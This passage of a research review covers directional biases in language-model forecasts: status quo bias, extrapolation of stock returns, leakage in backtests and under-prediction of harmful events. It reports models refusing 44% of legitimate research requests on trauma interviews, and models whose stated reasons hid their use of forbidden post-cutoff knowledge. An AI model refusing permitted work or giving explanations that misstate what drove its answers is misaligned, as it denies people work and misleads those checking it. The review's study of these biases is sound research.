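Any status quo bias in Metaculus's own bots might come from their prompt, which advises the model to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice has been there since at least the first quarter of 2025, when Wilson and Bash printed the same sentence. The prompt also tells the model that the criteria for yes "have not yet been satisfied", which makes yes sound like a change even when the question is whether something will continue.

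The instruction to give the status quo extra weight makes sense for a forecaster who overreacts to the news. But if a model has already allowed for how rarely the status quo changes, the extra weight counts that rarity twice, and a careful estimate of 30% might become 20%. If a model leans toward yes, the instruction could cancel that error and leave the forecast about right.

Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own in spring 2026, nearly all with the same prompt and different models. This design works well for comparing models, but it can't isolate the effect of the prompt's instruction about the status quo. Metaculus could measure that effect by running one model on the same questions with and without the instruction, then comparing the signed errors on questions where yes means change. If the bias appeared only with the instruction, there would be no need to look for its cause in training.

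Other bot makers deliberately build in a preference for the status quo, and forecasters can use the term "status quo bias" to mean a sensible habit. ManticAI, a forecasting startup whose bot won the first-quarter prize in 2025, told Wilson and Bash that its system used basic techniques such as "base rates, status quo bias".

Godzin used a more specific prompt, in which he told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve yes. This may have helped pgodzinai achieve its good calibration, since about a third of the questions did resolve yes that quarter. But the bot also combined eight runs of two models and grouped related questions, so the prompt alone can't explain the result.

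A fixed base rate can also go out of date. In the second quarter of 2025, 20% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 35% to all of them would have had a signed error of +15 points, although the same answer would have been almost perfectly calibrated two quarters earlier. A base rate for a specific kind of event, such as how often Cabinet nominees withdraw, should be more stable than one for a whole website.

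### What the surveys of bot makers show

Metaculus surveys bot makers after each tournament, and in autumn 2025 base rates looked helpful. Its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* had 39 respondents, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, explicitly calculating base rates had a correlation of 0.38 with the bot's score, and 40% of the top fifteen did so, compared with 7% of the lower half. Capping forecasts at a minimum and maximum had a correlation of 0.48, as mentioned earlier, and 47% of the top fifteen used caps, compared with 29% of the lower half.

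Neither result recurred in spring 2026. Across 41 bots, Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* reports correlations with score of +0.02 for calculating base rates and −0.03 for capping. Bots whose code pushed forecasts away from 50% tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30. None of the 33 features in the survey was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

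The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the autumn correlations cover only prize winners and the spring ones include other bots. The samples are also small, so the autumn result may have been partly luck. With 41 bots, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be hard to explain by chance, so the spring survey could have missed a modest benefit from base rates.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that base rates caused the better scores, because makers who calculate base rates may also do better research or use better models. It is similarly hard to isolate the effect of capping forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, a former Metaculus employee's bot, which capped its forecasts, averaged 9.5 points per question, while Metaculus's bot with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.6. But the two bots also had different prompts, and their 95% intervals overlapped, so the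 cap may not explain the difference. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one maker says that strong base rates, combined with forecasts from markets and other people, helped more than clever prompting. This is an informed opinion, but the maker used all of these together, so it doesn't show how much base rates helped on their own.

Neither survey measured signed error, so neither can show whether base rates or caps corrected a directional bias. Calculating a base rate could move a forecast either way, while caps raise very low forecasts and lower very high ones. On questions about rare changes, caps therefore push the forecast probability of change slightly too high, which counteracts any status quo bias and could hide a small one.

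### Tests outside the tournaments

Few published studies test whether recent models under-predict change. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Only one beat a constant forecast at the base rate, and all five were overconfident. The paper's calibration errors, from 0.12 to 0.40, are unsigned, so they don't show whether the models under-predicted change.

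Several psychological studies use the term "status quo bias" to mean a preference rather than a bias in forecasts. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes earlier work in which models preferred change on average in one set of experiments and the status quo in another. Many of the earlier prompts did not separate calling an option the status quo, filling it in as the default and implying that someone recommended it. The new experiment varies these separately and elicits probabilities. This should help to explain the conflicting results, but a model that prefers to leave a policy alone may still forecast correctly that the government will change it.

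In the closest laboratory test, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) showed models a chart of a simulated series of numbers and asked for the next values. In this kind of series, each value's distance from the average is a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance, plus some noise. If the fraction is 0.5 and the latest value is 16 above average, the best forecast five steps ahead is 0.5 above average. A forecaster who believes the fraction is 0.8 expects the present state to last too long and will forecast 5.2 above average.

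GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the fraction nearly right when forecasting one step ahead. Their longer-term forecasts had biases like those of people, who tend to overestimate how long a present value will persist. This suggests that a status quo bias could depend on how far ahead a model forecasts, and the short-term questions in bot tournaments would tend to miss such a bias. However, all three models are old, and the charts gave them only numbers.

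ForecastBench would be a good place to run the test on current models. Half of its questions are generated from data series through fixed templates, so nobody would need to sort them one at a time. The questions about a tenfold increase in armed conflict are always about change, but such increases are so rare that a model has little room to under-predict them. The test would also need templates about more ordinary changes. In the nearest existing result, Yuan and colleagues reversed ForecastBench questions and found that GPT-5.1's forecasts leaned slightly toward yes. They didn't separate questions about change from the rest, so GPT-5.1 could still be giving change too little probability.

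## Forecasts of stock returns and the economy

Language models tend to expect the latest change in stock prices to continue, a mistake economists call over-extrapolation. They forecast another rise after a rise and another fall after a fall. This differs from status quo bias, in which a forecaster expects too little change. Over many months the errors from over-extrapolation can cancel, so they show up as a directional bias only if a researcher averages the forecasts made after rises separately from those made after falls.

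### Ranking stocks by their recent returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, worked mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They tested it on 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the next week. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o a table of the ten stocks' returns over the previous twelve weeks, without company names or dates, and asked it to rank the stocks and state its confidence.

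Chen and colleagues then estimated how much each past week's return affected the ranking. The latest week counted more than ten times as much as the week before it for GPT-4o, and about three times as much for the human contestants. But stocks that had done well in recent weeks tended to do a little worse in the next, so the stocks that GPT-4o and the humans ranked highly tended to have lower returns afterwards.

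Leaving out names and dates makes it harder, but not impossible, for a model to recall what happened, so the researchers also built contests from 2024 returns, after GPT-4o's training data ended. An extra ten points of return in the latest week moved a stock up about 2.6 places in these contests, compared with 2.3 places in similar contests from 2023. Memory of the outcomes therefore doesn't explain the extrapolation.

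The researchers also relabelled the same numbers as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows, and the weights barely changed. Cash flows and stock returns can follow different patterns, so this suggests that GPT-4o treats any sequence of financial figures in much the same way. It could summarise the research on short-term reversals in stock returns when asked, but its rankings didn't reflect that research.

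In another test, GPT-4o received twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and predicted whether the market would rise, fall or stay flat over the next six months. The latest month again had the most influence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview gave similar answers, which correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.74.

Chen and colleagues used this test to evaluate four additions to the prompt. Without any addition, an extra point of return in the latest month raised GPT-4o's answer by 0.092 on a scale from −1 for a falling market to 1 for a rising one. Telling the model to choose a suitable statistical model reduced this effect to 0.076. The most effective addition, a summary of research on extrapolation with advice to consider whether the recent pattern might reverse, reduced it by just under a third, to 0.062. The measure used here could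 show whether an instruction had worked, unlike the one in OptimismBench's warning experiment.

### Optimistic averages, missing extremes

To look for optimism, Chen and colleagues picked 500 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. They gave GPT-4o five to ten years of monthly returns for each and asked for the expected return next month, a low value that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

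The expected return averaged 2.0% across the 485 usable forecasts. Past returns in the prompts averaged 1.38%, and actual returns in the following month averaged 1.12%. The gap between the forecasts and the past returns is too large to be chance. The gap between the forecasts and the actual returns could be chance in this sample (p = 0.11), because monthly stock returns vary widely, but it was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts.

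Fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's expected returns were negative. That alone isn't a fault, since investors would rarely hold a stock they expected to lose money, and a sensible forecaster would treat a stock's bad decade partly as bad luck. But the model also raised its forecasts for stocks with good histories. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the answers averaged 4.11%, which compounds to 62% a year.

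The high and low values complicate the picture:

| Next month's return | Share implied by GPT-4o's forecasts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 10% | 11.4% |
| Between the two | 80% | 69.3% |
| Above the high value | 10% | 19.3% |

Very good months happened almost twice as often as GPT-4o forecast, so by this report's definition it was pessimistic about them, even though it was optimistic about the average. If it had simply shifted the whole range of outcomes upwards, too many returns would have landed below its low value and too few above its high one. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have made a better range, containing 78% of outcomes.

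Executives do much worse than GPT-4o. In a survey of chief financial officers that Ben-David, Graham and Harvey published in 2013, the stock market's return fell inside the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. This comparison overstates GPT-4o's advantage, though, because the model was given years of past returns, and people also do better when they have such data. The 36% figure also isn't evidence of optimism, since a range can be too narrow without being too high.

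GPT-4o's optimism also depended on how Chen and colleagues displayed the past returns. Its forecasts were above the historical average when they showed the last twelve months as a bar chart of returns, but below it when they showed the same months as a line chart of prices. The two sets of forecasts differed by 1.76 percentage points, almost three times the original gap between the forecasts and past returns. People in an earlier experiment, by contrast, were less optimistic after seeing the bar chart.

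In all these tests a high number was also good news, so the results could reflect a tendency to give high numbers rather than optimism. Relabelling the returns as cash flows can't separate the two explanations, because high cash flow is also good news. Presenting the figures as monthly increases in a company's costs could separate them, because an optimistic model would then forecast too low, while a model that favours high numbers would still forecast too high.

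### Extrapolation without optimism

In a second stock study, *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecasts and the actual returns both averaged 1.1%, so the signed error was about zero, but the model still extrapolated strongly.

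They then tried to correct the bias. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk Green gave in January 2026, reports that prompts help so little that correcting the bias effectively requires changing the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). Gao and colleagues compared two prompts with fine-tuning on actual returns from 2001 to 2011.

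| | Effect of an extra 10 points of return in the latest month | Average for next month |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B as released | +3.9 points | 1.1% |
| Told that it is a rational investor | +4.3 points | – |
| Warned against extrapolation | +2.3 points | – |
| Fine-tuned | −1.2 points | 2.9% |
| Actual returns | −0.5 points | 1.1% |

The warning removed about 41% of the effect, somewhat more than the best prompt did for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning reversed the effect, and the model forecast a larger reversal than occurred. The fine-tuned model's forecasts were on average 1.8 percentage points too high per month, whereas the original model's errors canceled out over time. Gao and colleagues report these averages but describe fine-tuning as a successful correction.

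### The persistence that forecasts imply

Nobody knows the true expected return of a stock, so it is hard to say exactly how much extrapolation is too much. *Behavioral Economics of AI* avoids this problem by using simulated series. The researchers set the persistence of these series, which is the fraction of each value's distance from the average that carries over to the next value, and compared it with the persistence implied by the models' forecasts.

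Suppose the average is zero and the true persistence is 0.2. The best forecast is then 4 when the latest value is 20, and −2 when it is −10. Now suppose a model forecasts 13 and −5 instead. Its forecasts differ by 18 and the latest values by 30, so its implied persistence is 18/30 = 0.6, three times the true figure. A persistence of 0.6 alone would give forecasts of 12 and −6. The model's forecasts are each one higher, so it also has a separate upward bias.

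When a regression line is fitted to many forecasts, its slope measures extrapolation and its intercept measures any constant tendency to forecast too high or too low. The charts in *Behavioral Economics of AI* show only the slopes, so they don't show whether the models also tended to forecast too high.

GPT-4 and the other large models got the persistence nearly right one step ahead. Like people, the smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) had slopes that were too high, especially when the true persistence was low. When the prompt included the exact equation behind the series, the large models' one-step forecasts became more biased, although the same information makes no difference to people's forecasts.

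These results agree with the stock study on GPT-4o, which extrapolated too much in both, but differ on stronger models. The large models forecast the simulated series well, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are newer, extrapolated from S&P 500 returns about as much as GPT-4o did. The longer horizon may explain part of this difference. The S&P 500 forecasts covered the next six months, and the large models also made errors on simulated series when forecasting five steps ahead.

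Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on simulated series and found overreaction at every level of persistence. They checked whether forecasts that the model had raised since the previous round turned out too high. When the true persistence was zero, a forecast raised by ten points ended up 4.6 points too high on average. Some of this measured overreaction may come from random scatter in the forecasts, because a forecast that is five points too high by accident counts both as an upward revision and as an overestimate. Such scatter doesn't bias the slope in *Behavioral Economics of AI* in either direction.

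### Named series and bare numbers

Models might forecast a named asset, about which they have read a great deal, differently from a list of anonymous numbers. None of the studies so far can test this, because the stock studies also hid the companies' names. Chen and colleagues did give GPT-4o simulated numbers that they described as monthly stock market returns. The model extrapolated about as much from series built to reverse their recent movements as from series built to continue them. Twelve numbers are too few to estimate persistence well, so a forecaster might reasonably fall back on a fixed guess about it, but for stock returns that guess should be close to zero.

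Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared forecasts of named and unnamed series. They gave up to 30 models the early part of an explosively growing series, such as Covid-19 cases in one country or consumer prices during a hyperinflation, and asked for a range of future values. On unnamed series, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts, mainly because they set the upper end of the range too high. By contrast, larger models did better on the stable series in *Behavioral Economics of AI*.

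Optimism doesn't explain this upward error, because forecasts that growth would continue appear both in the data on US house prices before the crash, where growth was good for owners, and in the data on epidemics, where it was bad for everyone.

When the prompt named the country and start date of a Covid-19 series, the correlation between capability and accuracy rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the series made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend. Its middle forecast was about seven million times too high.

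The name may have improved the Covid-19 forecasts by leading the models to apply the general pattern that epidemics peak, or by helping them recall how many cases that country went on to have. Only the first effect would help with forecasting a new epidemic.

### Memory in economic backtests

The same problem affects backtests, in which researchers ask a model to forecast past events as though they had not happened yet. Growth and inflation figures appear throughout the training text, and a model that remembers them can look unbiased. Suppose economic growth averages 2%, and a model with no memory of the outcomes would forecast 3% on average. If the model gives the remembered figure 80% of the weight, its average forecast is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2%. The backtest would then show a bias of 0.2 percentage points, even though the model's forecasts of the real future would be one percentage point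 too high on average.

Researchers often just tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether this works by giving models the same economic statistics under two different dates. One version of the prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005, the US central bank's interest rate as 3%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%. The model was told to forecast the interest rate a year later without using any knowledge from after May 2002. In the published example, the open model Kimi-K2 reasoned from the central bank's behaviour in the 1990s and forecast 5%, the actual rate in May 2006.

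That could be memory, sound reasoning or luck. The second version kept the same three figures and ban but moved the current date to 15 February 2030. A model that obeyed the ban would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should differ only by random variation. If the real date leads to different forecasts, the model is probably using forbidden knowledge that it associates with that date.

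Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. For each date, they collected 100 answers to each version from each of three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared the answers to the two versions. All three models failed for all three kinds of forecast. When given the figures for November 2008, during a deep recession, every model gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one. When given the figures for May 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, every model forecast higher growth under the real date.

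A failed test doesn't prove that a model remembered the outcome. A forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the banking crisis, so a model that mentions it in a forecast from that month breaks the test's rules but isn't necessarily using later information. A second version of the test, in which the ban started on the forecast date, produced a clearer case. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 cited the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

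Such admissions were rare. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave reasons that seemed to use only permitted information, yet its forecasts changed with the date. A model's explanations are therefore not enough to rule out that it relied on memory.

The tests can also fail because a model reacts to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by giving the models the same figures under future dates up to 2035. The forecasts usually varied much less across these dates than between the real and fake dates, but Qwen3's growth and inflation forecasts based on the latest figures, from February 2025, varied about as much in both comparisons. Passing the tests wouldn't guarantee a clean backtest either, since knowledge of later events could affect both versions in the same way.

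### Growth and inflation before the figures are out

Live forecasts avoid the memory problem. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate sixteen US economic indicators every hour until each was officially released. Over six months, GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists on the main score.

That score squares the errors in the stock market reaction that each estimate implies, so it can't show whether the models expected too much growth or too little inflation. Six months would also be too short to establish a bias in the growth forecasts, because the government publishes a first GDP estimate only once a quarter.

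*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) examines whether a model's view of the economy tracks the optimism of chief financial officers, even after accounting for professional forecasts and consumer surveys. A close match would show that the model's outlook resembles that of executives, but both could still be too optimistic.

The prompt might also affect whether a model forecasts inflation too high or too low. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models receive the same data but forecast inflation either as someone who remembers the 1970s or as someone whose career began in calmer times. Both characters draw on the same training text, so the models' memory of the 2021 inflation surge can't easily explain a difference between the forecasts. That memory could still make both sets of forecasts look more accurate than live forecasts would be.

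### Human text as an explanation

Chen and colleagues attribute the biases to training on human writing, which is full of commentary predicting that trends will continue. The resemblance to people supports this explanation but is only partial. Human contestants reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, while GPT-4o gave recent gains the most weight, and the two kinds of chart affected people and GPT-4o in opposite ways. A model could also learn to continue patterns without reading any financial commentary, because pretraining consists of predicting what comes next in a text. This explanation would account equally well for the extrapolation of cash flows and epidemics.

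Gao and colleagues suggest that both pretraining and later training on human feedback may contribute to the bias. They take the failure of prompts to correct it as a sign that it lies in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But both stages adjust the parameters, so this doesn't show which stage is responsible. The effect of fine-tuning doesn't either, since fine-tuning can change a bias whichever stage produced it.

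Merrill and colleagues compared the base and chat (post-trained) versions of two Llama 3.1 models. They gave each version the start of 100 simulated epidemics, in which infections grew explosively and later fell, and the start of 100 series with steady growth. Post-training made the long-range forecasts of the epidemics worse. The error score was at least ten times higher in 41% of the epidemics for the model with 70 billion parameters and in 63% for the one with 405 billion. Forecasts of the steady series did not worsen in this way.

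Pretraining text therefore can't fully explain errors of this kind, at least in Llama. These figures are ratios between the two versions, so they don't show how much the base models already over-extrapolated. The comparison also doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible.

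## Forecasts of harmful events and of individual people's lives

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, might also make it underestimate the probability of harmful events. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) suggested this in *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors*, after testing whether five open chat models could predict which online discussions would end in a personal attack.

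### Predicting personal attacks

The discussions came from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles and from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Sicilia and Alikhani describe the test set as 100 conversations from each site that ended in a personal attack and 100 that didn't. They cut each conversation off at a random point, asked the model whether it would end in a personal attack, and had the model reason briefly before answering 1 for yes or 0 for no.

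For answers like these, the signed error is the share of conversations in which the model predicted an attack minus the share that ended in one. The last two columns of the table are averages over the two sites, calculated from the published signed errors, accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number).

| Model | Signed error, Wikipedia | Signed error, Reddit | Mean | Attacks caught | False alarms |
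|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | −0.46 | −0.53 | −0.49 | 13% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.48 | −0.34 | −0.41 | 22% | 9% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −0.44 | −0.32 | −0.38 | 26% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.12 | +0.10 | −0.01 | 68% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.09 | 75% | 55% |

Qwen2's −0.53 on Reddit would be impossible if half the conversations ended in attacks, because even a model that never predicted an attack would get −0.50. For all five models, the other scores fit a test set in which about 54% of the Wikipedia conversations and 61% of the Reddit ones ended in attacks, which could explain the −0.53.

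A signed error of −0.49 also doesn't mean that Qwen2's probabilities were 49 points too low. Suppose a model assigns every conversation a 40% chance of ending in an attack, when the true figure is 50%. Its probabilities are ten points too low, but if it has to answer yes or no, it will answer no every time and its signed error will be −0.50.

Sicilia and Alikhani then asked for a likelihood from 1 to 10 and counted anything above 5 as a yes. This moved Qwen2's bias from −0.49 to −0.41, Mixtral's from −0.38 to −0.29 and Mistral 7B's from −0.41 to −0.36, but barely changed that of the two Llama models. Because a 5 still counted as a no, a model that hedged by often choosing 5 would still have looked biased against predicting attacks.

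Platt scaling worked much better on average. After Sicilia and Alikhani fitted a slope and an intercept to 50 conversations, the mean signed error on the remaining ones was +0.04 for Qwen2, −0.08 for Mistral 7B and +0.11 for Mixtral. But these averages combine large errors in opposite directions. Qwen2's error was +0.23 on Wikipedia and −0.15 on Reddit, and Mixtral's was −0.15 on Wikipedia and +0.36 on Reddit.

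Mixtral's corrected scores on Reddit are almost exactly what it would have got by predicting an attack in every conversation. This can happen even when the correction works as intended. If a model's original answers contain little information, the best correction moves them all close to the base rate. On a set where 61% of conversations end badly, 61% is a reasonable forecast for each of them, but the scorer rounds it to "yes" every time, which is useless for telling the conversations apart.

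### Whether refusal training is to blame

Developers use human preferences to train models not to spread harm. Sicilia and Alikhani suspect that this training may not teach models the difference between predicting an attack and encouraging one. Even if a model does learn the difference, its preference data may contain few harmful outcomes, and it may learn to treat them as rare. Either way, it would give harmful events too little probability. They present both explanations as speculation and add that the pretraining text could also be responsible.

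There is some evidence that models confuse describing harm with promoting it. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) reports that models refused 44% of requests on average when researchers asked them to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. Although the prompts explained that the request was for research, some refusals cited a rule against content that "promotes or glorifies violence".

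A model that rarely writes attacks can still predict them. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) found that language models seldom write offensive comments without further training, which they attributed to built-in safety mechanisms. But when they gave GPT-4o four labelled examples and asked it to classify Wikipedia conversations from the same collection, it predicted attacks in 73.6% of them. Only half ended in an attack, so its signed error was about +24 points. On a set of Reddit threads, the error was about +19 points.

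A model's reluctance to write attacks would matter more in a system that forecasts by having the model continue the conversation, because the attacks would be missing from the continuations. Zhang and colleagues built such a system and avoided the problem by fine-tuning a Mistral base model on real conversations, including hostile ones.

The base rate is a simpler explanation for the low forecasts of Qwen2 and the Mistral models. Most online discussions don't end in a personal attack. Suppose one in twenty does, and a certain kind of tense opening is eight times as common in those discussions as in the rest. The odds of an attack after such an opening are then 1/19 × 8 = 0.42, a probability of 30%, so "no" is the right answer. In a test set where half the conversations end in attacks, the probability after the same opening is 89%. Sicilia and Alikhani told the models where the conversation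 came from but not that the researchers had selected so many hostile ones.

The same model can under-predict attacks in one dataset and over-predict them in another. On Reddit, Qwen2 predicted an attack in about 11% of the conversations that ended in one and 5% of those that didn't. If it kept those rates on a forum where only 2% of conversations end in attacks, it would predict attacks in about 5% of all conversations, more than twice the true share.

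*Toxicity Ahead* (2025) tested two open models on discussions from GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. The models summarised each discussion up to the first toxic comment, then gave a probability that it would turn toxic. If forecasts of 50% or more count as a yes, the signed error was −22 points for Qwen2.5-32B and −11 points for Llama 3.3-70B on a set where 43% of discussions turned toxic. On a separate set where 21% turned toxic, the errors were −5 and +1 points. The sets differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if much of the apparent bias comes from the share of hostile discussions that researchers include.

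Qwen2.5 largely distinguished the discussions that turned toxic from those that stayed peaceful, but it gave the toxic ones probabilities that were too low for this set, in which 43% of discussions turned toxic. With a cutoff of 50%, it caught only 48% of the toxic discussions. Lowering the cutoff to 30% raised this to 86%, with eight false alarms among 207 peaceful discussions.

The base rate may not explain everything. In an earlier study, *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) told models how often conversations of a given kind ended in an attack, and GPT-4 still showed "bias against conflict" compared with the other models. In their published examples, GPT-4 put the chance of conflict at 60% and 25% for two conversations that ended in conflict, while Llama-2 70B put it at 70% and 60%. But these are only two conversations, and comparing models doesn't show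 which is more accurate.

People, who have had no refusal training, also under-predict attacks. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read Change My View discussions one comment at a time and could raise an alarm at any point. Half the discussions assigned to each volunteer ended in an attack. In the second round, after practice and feedback, the volunteers caught 55.6% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 15.6% of the other discussions. They therefore predicted attacks in about 36% of discussions, 14 points below the actual rate. Some of the misses may have come from waiting too long for another comment, which wasn't possible in Sicilia and Alikhani's test. Qwen2's error was also much larger than the volunteers'.

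The two Llama models also count against the hypothesis. Meta post-trained them to avoid harm too, but on average the larger one predicted about the right number of attacks and the smaller one predicted too many. Refusal training might be stronger or broader at some companies than at others, but Sicilia and Alikhani had no measure of that. They also asked only whether an attack would occur, never whether the conversation would end without one, so a general bias toward "no" would look the same as a reluctance to predict harm. Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training tends to raise Llama's probabilities for whatever event a question names and lower Qwen's, which could explain some of the difference without any effect specific to harm.

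On Reddit, the models that under-predicted attacks did so most in discussions of ethics and morality, and least in those about politics and law or culture and identity. This doesn't obviously fit the explanation that refusal training causes the errors, since refusal training might be expected to have the most effect on sensitive subjects like politics and identity. But the pattern may just reflect how common attacks are in each topic, because a model that almost always predicts no attack will have the largest error where attacks are most common.

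Sicilia and Alikhani didn't test base models, and even a comparison with base models wouldn't isolate the effect of refusal training. A developer could isolate it by post-training one base model twice, once with the refusal examples and once without, and keeping everything else the same. Both versions would then estimate the probability of an attack in the same conversations, using a prompt that states how many conversations end in attacks.

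The Reddit threads that Zhang and colleagues used would suit this experiment. Each thread ends either in a personal attack or in a comment that changed the original poster's mind, so the two outcomes are complementary and already known. If refusal training makes a model reluctant to predict harm, the version with that training should give a lower probability to an attack and a higher one to a change of mind. If the training only makes the model lean toward "no", both probabilities should fall.

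Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, showed that the bias can be removed without knowing its cause. They fine-tuned models on thousands of Change My View discussions with known endings and chose the cutoff that gave the best accuracy. Mistral 7B then correctly predicted 76% of attacks and wrongly predicted attacks in 35% of peaceful discussions. On an even split, that is a signed error of about +5 points. Sicilia and Alikhani had found that a chat version of the model was strongly biased against predicting attacks.

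### Forecasts of war

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, found that models mostly over-predicted deaths in war, the opposite of what we would expect if refusal training made them reluctant to predict harm in general. She gave Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o the name of one of 22 countries and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level. She sorted the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent incident. The percentages of predicted escalations below follow from her published precision and recall.

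| News coverage | Cases | Escalated | Llama 3.3 predicted | GPT-4o predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (such as Myanmar and South Sudan) | 210 | 25% | 100% | 69% |
| Medium (such as Ukraine) | 330 | 22% | 64% | 39% |
| High (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) | 120 | 4% | 29% | 0% |
| All | 660 | 20% | 69% | 41% |

Llama predicted escalation in every case from the least covered countries, although escalation occurred in only a quarter of them. Across all cases, its signed error was about +49 points and GPT-4o's was about +21 points. Both are chat models, so their training against harm didn't stop them from predicting escalation far too often.

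GPT-4o's forecasts for the most covered countries are the exception. It never predicted an escalation there and missed all five that happened, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova treats this as a mirror image of Llama's failure, but GPT-4o's signed error in these countries was much smaller, at −4 points, because "no" was the right answer 96% of the time.

Nemkova concludes that the models categorise countries instead of forecasting changes. Llama's answers would make sense if it had been asked whether Myanmar is at war, but it was asked whether the killing would get worse, and even in a terrible war most months are not much deadlier than the last. If that is right, the models are confusing the level of violence with its change, which is different from pessimism. A pessimistic model should also over-predict escalation in peaceful countries. Llama did so to a lesser extent,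 but GPT-4o did not.

She traces the problem to the training text, since Myanmar gets 0.29 articles per violent incident and Israel 63.9. But coverage is hard to separate from the kind of conflict. Several of the countries with little coverage have long civil wars, while Poland and Belarus, which are in the group with the most coverage, had almost no armed conflict. A model could treat these countries differently because of what it has read about them, regardless of how much it has read.

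More information didn't reliably improve forecasts. When Nemkova added monthly counts of violent incidents for the previous three months, GPT-4o's overall F1 score fell from 0.333 to 0.168. In the most covered countries, it started to predict escalations, and three of about 27 predictions were correct. A small statistical model that used eleven figures about recent violence, and no country names, had an F1 score of 0.402. It over-predicted escalation about as much as GPT-4o had without the incident counts, partly because its training gave the rare escalations extra weight.

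An earlier study by Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, had GPT-4 and Llama 2 estimate the number of deaths in five countries. GPT-4's estimates for Ethiopia were off by an average of 447 deaths a month, but this figure doesn't show whether they tended to be too high or too low.

Illness is another case against a general reluctance to predict harm, since the long-range epidemic forecasts described earlier tended to run too high.

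### Forecasts about individual people

Forecasts about individuals may be too hopeful for a different reason. Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, had GPT-4 forecast outcomes for individuals and found its predictions overly positive. The bias shrank when they kept the data and conditions the same but reframed the task so that the outcomes no longer concerned people. In the abstract, they describe the bias as pronounced but give no figure.

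A strong design changes only the subject of the forecast. Suppose a model is told that a trainee made several mistakes in her first month and fewer in her second, and is asked to predict whether she will pass her probation. The researcher then presents the same figures as faults in a new machine and asks for the equivalent forecast. If the model gives the trainee a better chance than the machine, its optimism isn't just a habit of giving high numbers or of expecting improvement to continue. The researcher still needs to know the outcomes, because the forecast for the machine could be too low.

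Liu and Kirshner's further variations suggest that part of the bias comes from GPT-4's ability to build a positive story out of qualitative information. A written description of a trainee can include details that fit such a story, like her determination to learn from mistakes, while a row of numbers does not. But the information stayed the same when Liu and Kirshner reframed the task, so the story must depend partly on whether it is about a person.

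Politeness could explain this. Human raters may prefer answers that are kind about people, and a model trained on their preferences could learn to be encouraging even when asked for a forecast. Raters would have no such reason to prefer kind answers about machines. Pretraining is another possible source, because people also write generously about each other in references, profiles and obituaries.

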